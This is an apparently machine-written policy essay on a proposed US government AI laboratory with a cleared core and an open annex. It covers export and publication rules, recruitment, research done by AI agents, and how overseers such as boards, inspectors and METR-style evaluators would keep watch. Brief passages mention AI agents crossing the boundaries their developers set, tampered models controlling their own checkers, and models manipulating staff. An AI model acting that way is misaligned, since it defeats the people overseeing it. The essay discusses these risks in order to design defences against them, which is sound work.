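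Mondaq's *Fundamental Research, National Security, And The Quiet Shift Facing Universities* described the directive as "still-current" in March 2026, and no president appears to have withdrawn it. In principle, annex managers could publish a result or ask an official to classify it, but they would have little basis for permanently withholding an unclassified result.

The export rules on civilian and military technology have a matching exemption for technology that comes out of fundamental research, if the researchers intend to publish it. They can share it even with colleagues from China, but they lose the exemption if they accept restrictions for national security or commercial reasons. If the core could veto annex papers, the annex might therefore need export licences for some of the foreign staff it was meant to attract.

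A government site may have more freedom here than a university. The Commerce Department's rules allow a federal agency or a federally funded research centre to review its scientists' work under its own release system. But the exemption covers research results, not controlled information that the core sends to the annex, so annex staff would be safest if the core sent them none.

On 19 November 2026 the Commerce Department removed the export category for closed model weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The change helps a little, but officials could still control a particular model by letter, as they did with Anthropic's in June.

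The pressure on the exemption comes mostly through rules about who may take part:

- The Pentagon announced measures in January that include barring research money for certain companies linked to China's military and building automated tools to detect foreign influence, according to Edwards (2026), in *Emil Michael Announces Key Actions to Safeguard DOW-Funded Research*.
- The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026) called in August for protection that doesn't unduly slow innovation. MeriTalk's *White House Strategy Sets National Security Tech Priorities for Federal R&D* reports that it also included automated vetting of research proposals and continuous monitoring of funded projects.
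- Willrich, summarising the strategy for Lawfare, notes that it proposes more scrutiny of foreign personnel in research.
- A bill in Congress would stop federal money for fundamental research in collaboration with a broad set of Chinese institutions, including universities that support China's defence.

None of these would classify an annex's results, so a laboratory might be free to publish all of them and still have trouble admitting the foreign researchers who would produce them.

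If annex managers did create a grey area, it would be expensive. Donovan cites a study by JASON, a group of scientists that advises the government, based partly on costs at the University of Oklahoma. One building for controlled research cost $2 million, and an office fit for classified work cost $7 million. With upkeep and four security staff, a programme that does $1 million to $3 million of research a year might spend about as much on security as on the research. A large annex would spend less per project, since one fence and one compliance office can serve many projects, but it would still be paying to protect work it had judged safe enough for uncleared people.

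### What the core's questions would reveal

If the core asked the annex for a new test of whether models can design computer chips, a foreign intelligence service that learned of the request could guess that the core expected its next model to be good at this. The request would give away that priority even if the scores stayed secret. Ten dated requests over a year might show the outline of the core's research plan.

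A halt in publication can be just as revealing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He concluded that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to urge that the Soviet Union build one. If annex researchers had published steadily on a topic and the core suddenly took it over, rivals could draw a similar conclusion.

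The core protects itself best by asking the annex for very little. Annex researchers could choose their own projects within broad subjects, and core staff could read everything and use what they liked without anyone outside knowing which papers those were. When the core had to ask for something, it could hide the request in a long list of similar ones. But if it added five decoys to every real question, annex staff would spend most of their commissioned time on the decoys.

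Conversation is harder to hide in this way. If a core researcher advises an annex colleague against an experiment, the colleague learns that the core has probably tried it. If core staff say nothing, annex staff could waste much of their computing time repeating experiments that have already failed in the core.

The core could publish some of its failures after a delay, when they would no longer show what it was working on. It could also release failures from many projects in one list, so that outsiders couldn't tell which project each came from. Either would take reviewers' time, and negative results are the easiest for a busy laboratory to leave unpublished.

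An annex near the core would also help a foreign intelligence service identify the core's staff. A visiting researcher could learn who worked in the core, who seemed unhappy and who had money trouble by eating in the same canteen. Separate sites would reduce this risk but also prevent the chance conversations that make it worth having the annex nearby.

### When the annex finds something valuable

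Officials could classify an annex result that turned out to matter. If the person who found it were a foreigner, they would then have no right to work on it, and the colleagues who took it over might understand it less well.

Something similar happened in 1978, when the government imposed a secrecy order on a cipher device that George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, wanted to patent. He and his university objected publicly, and the government lifted the order within months. This suggests that researchers can resist such orders, but Davida had the support of his university and the press. A visiting researcher working for the government on a temporary visa might not want to contest one.

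Classifying an idea after its discovery would also protect the core less than it might seem, because the inventor would still know it. A Chinese or Indian researcher who went home might have no duty to keep the idea secret, since it was unclassified when they found it.

Annex managers could reduce these losses by having a reviewer compare each project, before it began, with a published list of topics that might need classification. The reviewer would steer foreign researchers away from projects likely to need it. Results outside the list would stay open even if they proved useful. This would sometimes mean publishing a discovery that core staff would rather have kept secret, and officials would be under great pressure to break the promise the first time that happened. An agreed limit on publication delays, such as three months, would be easier to keep to than an absolute rule, though it might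 raise the export problem again.

### Why researchers would join, and why they might not

The two parts of the laboratory would divide staff largely by nationality. Citizens could hope to move into the core, but most foreigners would have to become citizens first, whatever their ability. Annex researchers would know that colleagues in the core with weaker records could use the newest model. Some would accept this for the computers and the freedom to publish, but many could get better pay at a company.

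Giving the annex the same pay and computing budget as the core would help. So would a director with the same standing as the core's, because a laboratory's managers tend to favour the part that officials ask about. An independent institute might manage this better than a department of the same laboratory. The annex would then compete for researchers mainly with universities, where many have worse computers, and it could win without giving anyone access to the core.

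The annex could also help the core recruit. American recruits could start there immediately and do useful open work during the months that a clearance takes, while managers judged their ability. This is among the most practical reasons to have an annex, but it does not help foreigners.

Inside the core, the main problem would be restrictions on publishing. In a 2004 study, the economist Scott Stern compared the job offers that young biologists received. Because each person had several offers, he could separate the effect of a publishing policy from differences in talent. Employers that let their scientists publish offered about a quarter less pay. By that measure, an employer that forbade publishing would have to pay about a third more to be equally attractive (100 ÷ 75 = 1.33).

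Individuals differ widely from the average. Henry Sauermann and Michael Roach asked more than 1,900 American PhD students in science and engineering how much extra pay they would want in exchange for giving up publication. Most preferred to publish, but some wanted little or nothing extra to give it up. A core could therefore look for people who care less about their public record. It would lose some of the others, who could include the researchers a laboratory would most like to hire, those who value publication because they expect to be good at it.

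Neither study covered frontier AI, where pay is much higher and secrecy already common. The experience of AI companies shows that the effect is real but limited. Apple long barred its AI researchers from publishing, which critics blamed for its trouble recruiting them. In December 2016, its new head of AI research announced at a conference that they could publish. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had begun holding back some generative AI papers for six months, and that a former employee regarded being unable to publish as a career killer. Even so, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have kept hiring top researchers while publishing less about how they train their models.

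Those companies offer high salaries, shares, and work on the strongest models in the world. Their researchers also keep their reputations when they change companies, because everyone in the industry knows roughly who built what. A government core could match the models but probably not the pay, and compartments might hide who had done the best work, even from colleagues. The core would need some substitute for the public record, such as internal prizes, or references that a cleared reviewer could write and a future employer could trust. Declassifying papers after a year or two would be better still, since researchers who left could then show what they had done.

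## Would a small cleared core staffed largely by AI agents work, and who would check it?

AI agents are models that carry out long tasks on their own, such as writing and running an experiment. If they did most of a laboratory's research, the core might need so few people that clearance rules would hardly hurt it. Officials could clear 40 researchers far more easily than 400, and probably find 40 excellent ones among American citizens. Excluding foreign researchers would do less harm, because agents would do much of their work.

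The Decoder reports that one of Anthropic's scenarios describes something similar for business, with people keeping control of the direction while companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. This is a forecast, and it does not specify who the 100 people would be.

Whether agents would make up for the missing researchers depends on how they help. Suppose clearance rules exclude 30 percent of a laboratory's 400 researchers, leaving 280. In the table, one unit of output is the work of one researcher without AI.

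| What the agents do | Output with 400 people | Output with 280 people | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 400 | 280 | 30% |
| Double what each person gets done | 800 | 560 | 30% |
| Add the work of 400 more researchers | 800 | 680 | 15% |
| Add the work of 4,000 more researchers | 4,400 | 4,280 | 3% |

Agents that only make each person faster don't reduce the loss, because a competitor with its full staff would have the same agents and keep its advantage. The loss shrinks only when agents do a lot of work that doesn't depend on how many people direct them.

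### What agents do now

The evidence so far looks more like the second row of the table than the fourth. Anthropic says its model Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development (Campbell, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, 2026). That figure is for August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. But it includes work that people supervise, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

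In September OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined tasks a skilled researcher would need a few days to finish. People still set the priorities, and according to Help Net Security they had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully.

Both companies measured themselves, and a share of work done does not measure progress. Anthropic wrote in its public risk report in August that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). The best later estimate comes from METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models. Its staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November.

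METR thinks Anthropic's models are improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the range as 1.3 to 3 times. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the speedup, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of it. If so, the models would be improving about 1.2 times as fast as before if Anthropic did not use AI. If progress were proportional to the number of researchers, a core with AI and 60 percent of the researchers could match the full staff without AI (1.2 ÷ 2 = 0.6), but it would still fall behind a company with AI and a full staff.

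Anthropic's researchers told METR that they mostly use models as assistants and that fully autonomous work contributes less, though METR saw signs that this would change soon. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff who used the best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average. METR gave this figure little weight because it came from quick Slack polls and because one person's gain doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount.

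The doubling is uncertain. METR measured it with an index of benchmarks, which favours tasks that are easy to check. The estimate fell to 1.4 times when METR included models from all developers, according to *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) from Bot Mutiny, a little-known news site.

Estimates have risen quickly, though. The blogger thezvi recalls in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Anthropic estimated 1.5 or more in its document on its Opus 5.5 model and about 1.7 in the one on Haiku 5.5. METR's estimate was higher, partly because it included unreleased models. A Top Secret clearance can take more than a year, so a core planned from today's estimates might be the wrong size before its first recruits arrive.

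### The work that stays with people

Amdahl's law holds that when one part of a job speeds up, the other parts limit how much faster the whole job can go. If AI did 90 percent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the whole job would go only ten times faster. At Anthropic, Claude now writes most of the code, and human review has become the constraint, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

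Review would be a bigger constraint in a core, because someone has to check every program that runs beside the weights. If 1,000 agents each submitted five programs a day and each check took 20 minutes, the laboratory would need 208 reviewers working eight-hour days (5,000 × 20 minutes = 1,667 hours). At the same rate, 100 researchers would need about 21 reviewers. The core would have replaced its researchers with reviewers, who need clearances and would learn a good deal about the methods.

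Other agents could and probably would do most of the checking. People would then have to decide how far to trust the checkers, and an attacker who had tampered with the model might control both the agents doing the work and the agents checking it. Harris and Harris point out that the coding assistants researchers use, and the data behind them, are possible ways into a laboratory. AI agents have also crossed boundaries their developers set, so somebody has to watch what the agents do as well as what they write.

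The people left in an automated core would choose the experiments, judge the results and decide when to start a large training run. They would know most of the recipe, so dividing them into compartments would achieve little. A smaller staff would still make leaks much less likely. If each person had a one in 1,000 chance of leaking in a given year, cutting the staff from 400 to 40 would lower the yearly chance of a leak from about 33 percent to 4 percent, though almost any leak from the 40 would give away nearly everything.

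A small core would also make exceptions for foreigners more useful. The handful of foreigners an agency head can admit would fill few of the jobs in a large laboratory, but five would fill an eighth of the jobs in a core of 40. This may be the best argument that automation eases the staffing problem. But losing an exceptional researcher to a clearance rule would also hurt more, because so few people would make the important decisions.

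Automation may also change what most needs guarding. Harris and Harris write that training techniques can matter as much as weights, at least until AI systems do most of the research. After that, a thief with the weights and enough computers could use the stolen AI to rediscover many of the methods. Since weights are easier to wall off than methods, a core built mainly around protecting weights would make more sense in a heavily automated laboratory than it does now.

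### An assistant that has read everything

Need-to-know works because a person who hasn't read a file can't reveal it. An AI assistant that has read every file in an agency could reveal any of them to whoever asks. In that case "compartmentalization goes out the window", according to Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst who now runs a company that prepares documents for such systems, quoted in *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026). For example, he said, an analyst who works on Iraq could suddenly ask for the real names of American agents somewhere in Asia.

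Secrets can get into a model in two ways. If a developer trains the model on secret documents, some of their contents end up in the weights, and a user who asks the right question may be able to extract them. Nobody has a dependable way to remove a single document's contents from the weights afterwards. The developer can instead leave the weights unchanged and give the model documents to read while it answers, which is easier to control.

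German describes how companies that serve the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies use this second way, known as retrieval-augmented generation:

1. Software cleans the agency's files and puts them in separate libraries according to who may read them.
2. The analyst types a question, and the system searches only the libraries that the analyst has clearance to use.
3. The system passes the relevant passages to a commercial model running on secure servers, and the model uses them to write an answer.
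4. At the end of the session the system often deletes the questions and answers, so that nobody can use them for training later.

The Iraq analyst can't get China secrets this way, because the library has none and the model never learned any. German relies largely on people who sell these systems, and he gives no figures on how often the systems fail. When he wrote in April 2026, more than a million people had used the Pentagon's chatbot platform, GenAI.mil, but it handled only unclassified work.

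The method depends on the model itself containing no secrets, which would be hard to arrange in the core of an AI laboratory. The most useful research agent there would probably be trained on the laboratory's own code, experiments and mistakes. Anyone who stole its weights would also get the laboratory's methods, and any staff member who could query the agent might learn those methods without stealing anything.

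A laboratory could instead train a separate copy of the agent for each compartment, so that each copy could reveal only its own group's methods. This would require more computing power and leave more sets of weights to guard. Compartments already make researchers miss connections between groups' work, and the copies would miss them too. For example, no copy could notice that one group's data mixture suited another group's network design. No frontier developer appears to have published a test of this arrangement.

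The laboratory might also let one agent read everything and act as the only link between groups. It could tell a team to change a setting without explaining why, and a foreign intelligence service couldn't bribe it or threaten its family. But human liaisons would limit knowledge of all the groups' secrets to eight people, whereas 400 people could question the agent. A patient researcher might use a clever series of questions to extract something no liaison would have revealed. The laboratory would need to filter the agent's answers at least as strictly as a human reviewer would, and the filter would have to detect hints that give a method away.

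Deleting the sessions would also leave overseers with no record of what an agent had done or what people had told it to do. The core would need to keep logs of the kind that Just Security recommends, perhaps in a separate vault that only investigators could open.

### Fewer people who could object

A small staff makes leaks unlikely, but it also makes it less likely that anyone will report wrongdoing. Suppose each researcher who learned of a serious danger had a 1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one would report it is 98 percent among 400 researchers and 33 percent among 40. These numbers are invented, and people don't decide independently, but the direction seems right. AI agents wouldn't make up the difference, since they don't resign in protest and they take instructions from the people a whistleblower might need to report.

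Harris and Harris write that automated research agents could leave a laboratory's most advanced work under the control of "just a few people", or even one, and that security concerns would push the project to keep the group small. A researcher discussing OpenAI told them that the silo might one day consist of the company's president, Greg Brockman. They add that whoever runs the project could hold more power than any leader in history, and that nobody would be able to repair the project's checks and balances afterwards.

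Their proposals draw on talks with specialists in nuclear weapons:

- Several people would have to approve major decisions independently, and the project would check what instructions its most dangerous models receive.
- Nobody could question a model alone if tests showed that it was very good at persuasion.
- Overseers would talk to the technical staff directly and constantly. The Harrises say that some companies use their policy teams to filter what officials learn.
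- Researchers would have a duty to report problems, with legal protection if they contradicted their managers.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) draws on expert interviews about how a government project could reduce its risks, and takes no position on whether there should be one. It proposes that Congress create a civilian board of technical experts with binding power to approve or refuse the training of larger models and their use inside the project. The most consequential decisions would need a supermajority. The board's authority would resemble that of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's five commissioners, who set binding safety policy. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, on which the paper partly bases its method for choosing members, is weaker, because the Energy Department must respond to its recommendations but may reject them.

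Any technical employee could stop a training run at once by telling one designated person, who would have no contact with the model in case it had learned to manipulate people. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that a foreign agent could abuse this power to sabotage the project, but the damage would be small because a pause could last only about an hour unless someone senior agreed to extend it.

Staff could also use a dissent channel modelled on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's. A panel of three people outside the dissenter's chain of command would settle the dispute, and a surrogate could argue the case so that the dissenter stayed anonymous. This might work in a laboratory of 400, but in a core of 40, perhaps three people would understand the disputed experiment, so everyone would guess who had complained. It would also be hard to find panel members who didn't work with the dissenter.

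American law is uncertain here too. It protects contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, but a researcher who thinks the next model might be uncontrollable would struggle to prove anything so definite. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that Congress protect anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely. That wouldn't help much if the whistleblower lost their clearance, because courts rarely question clearance decisions and nobody can work in any core without a clearance.

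She would also limit how much agents may speed up the work. If they made development 30 times faster, she reasons, people might have to spend 30 times as many hours on review. A project that previously needed ten safety reviewers would then need 300, far more people than the automated core was meant to employ. The number could be much lower if reviewers checked a sample or had good tools. Project leaders who feared China might catch up would be under heavy pressure to raise the limit, though her proposal would require the board to approve the plan that set it.

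### How much would an overseer need to see?

METR's work at Anthropic suggests that an overseer needs access close to that of senior staff. Anthropic argues in *When AI builds itself* that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that the evidence has to come from inside the companies. METR's experience supports this. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a weak staff survey.

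Then METR's staff read the private version of the August report. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate there was just under a doubling, and the company said the true figure might plausibly exceed two. One of its leading indicators implied 1.97. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR concluded the public version "overall understates" the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

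Readers of the public report could not have worked this out. They can't check METR either, because Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and took out most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the removals made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster.

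METR kept the right to publish its main conclusions and to say whether they depended on removed evidence. A classified core could easily lose this safeguard, since the government could classify the conclusions too. A law could let evaluators publish a short verdict, and any disagreement with the project, without the project's consent. China would learn something about the core's progress from even a one-line verdict, so delaying publication by a few months might be worth accepting.

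The companies have promised outside evaluators more access. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down, and his company committed to hosting outside evaluators. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match this. McCandlish said METR's assessment had begun well before the pledge and was separate from it. The promises are voluntary and would not bind a government laboratory. Their value will depend on who picks the evaluators and what the company may remove from their findings.

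The table is an estimate of the access that different overseers would need in a government core.

| Overseer | What they would need to see | Likely tier |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator of dangerous abilities | Unreleased models without safeguards, and full transcripts of the tests | A clearance that covers the transcripts, but not the training recipe |
| Evaluator of research speed | Scores of unreleased models, records of computing power, experiment results, interviews with staff | Close to the top, because the results show which methods work |
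| Board that approves training runs | The safety argument for each model, and any record or person behind it | Every compartment that contributes to the model |
| Inspector general | Any record on demand, and staff in private | Every compartment, at least when investigating |
| Legislators | Findings, disputes, and any refusal to give overseers access | Through their office, although their staff need clearances |

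Hastings-Woodhouse would give the board the same access as contractors who work on site. In a compartmented core this may be too little, because a contractor might see only one compartment. She also suggests a special inspector general with technical expertise, like the one Congress created for reconstruction in Afghanistan. The Pentagon's own inspector general might not be enough even with the right experts, because the Defense Secretary can stop that office's inquiries into some sensitive subjects, though he must give Congress his reasons.

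Members of Congress don't go through a clearance investigation, but the executive branch can limit how many of them learn about a programme. For its most secret special access programmes, the Pentagon may brief only the senior members of the defence committees. Those members could hardly judge a claim about model behaviour without expert staff, so a useful law would also guarantee access for a few technical advisers.

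Qualified evaluators would be hard to find. Hastings-Woodhouse names METR and Redwood Research among the few American groups with the right expertise, and clearance rules would exclude their foreign staff. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's team at Anthropic amounted to about two and a half full-time people, who analysed data with tokens that Anthropic supplied free. Anthropic finished training two new models while they were there. The core's overseers would need their own AI agents to keep up, preferably ones the core hadn't built, and clearances from an agency that wasn't running the project.

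### The case that secrecy is safer

The counterargument is that openness has dangers too. A stolen model or method would let a careless rival build a dangerous system sooner, and published details of a safety review could also help that rival. A single national project could also stop American companies from racing each other. It could set one list of conditions for pausing, as Hastings-Woodhouse notes, without the risk that the least cautious competitor would gain.

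This seems right about the companies but much less convincing about China. Everyone Harris and Harris asked agreed that the project would use too much energy to hide. Beijing would therefore know the project existed but very little about its progress or precautions, and might assume the worst. The Americans could also wrongly assume the worst about China. Several Manhattan Project scientists came to believe that exaggerated estimates of German and Soviet progress had made their project less careful. For this reason, Hastings-Woodhouse would keep the team that tracks China separate from the developers.

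If the project paused because a model looked dangerous, the United States would want to convince China of it. She therefore proposes a group, perhaps at Sandia, to develop ways to check whether countries are keeping an agreement to limit AI. The group wouldn't need the strongest models, so it could work outside the core with lighter clearances and with foreign partners. This is one of the few jobs an annex would do better than the core.

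A laboratory can keep secrets from China and still admit inspectors. If 30 overseers joined a core of 40, and each of the 70 people had a one in 1,000 chance of leaking per year, the laboratory's yearly risk of a leak would rise from about 4 percent to 7 percent. Overseers who could enter every compartment would be attractive targets for spies, so their individual risk might be higher. The total would still probably be far below the 33 percent for a laboratory where 400 people know the recipe and each has a one in 1,000 chance of leaking.
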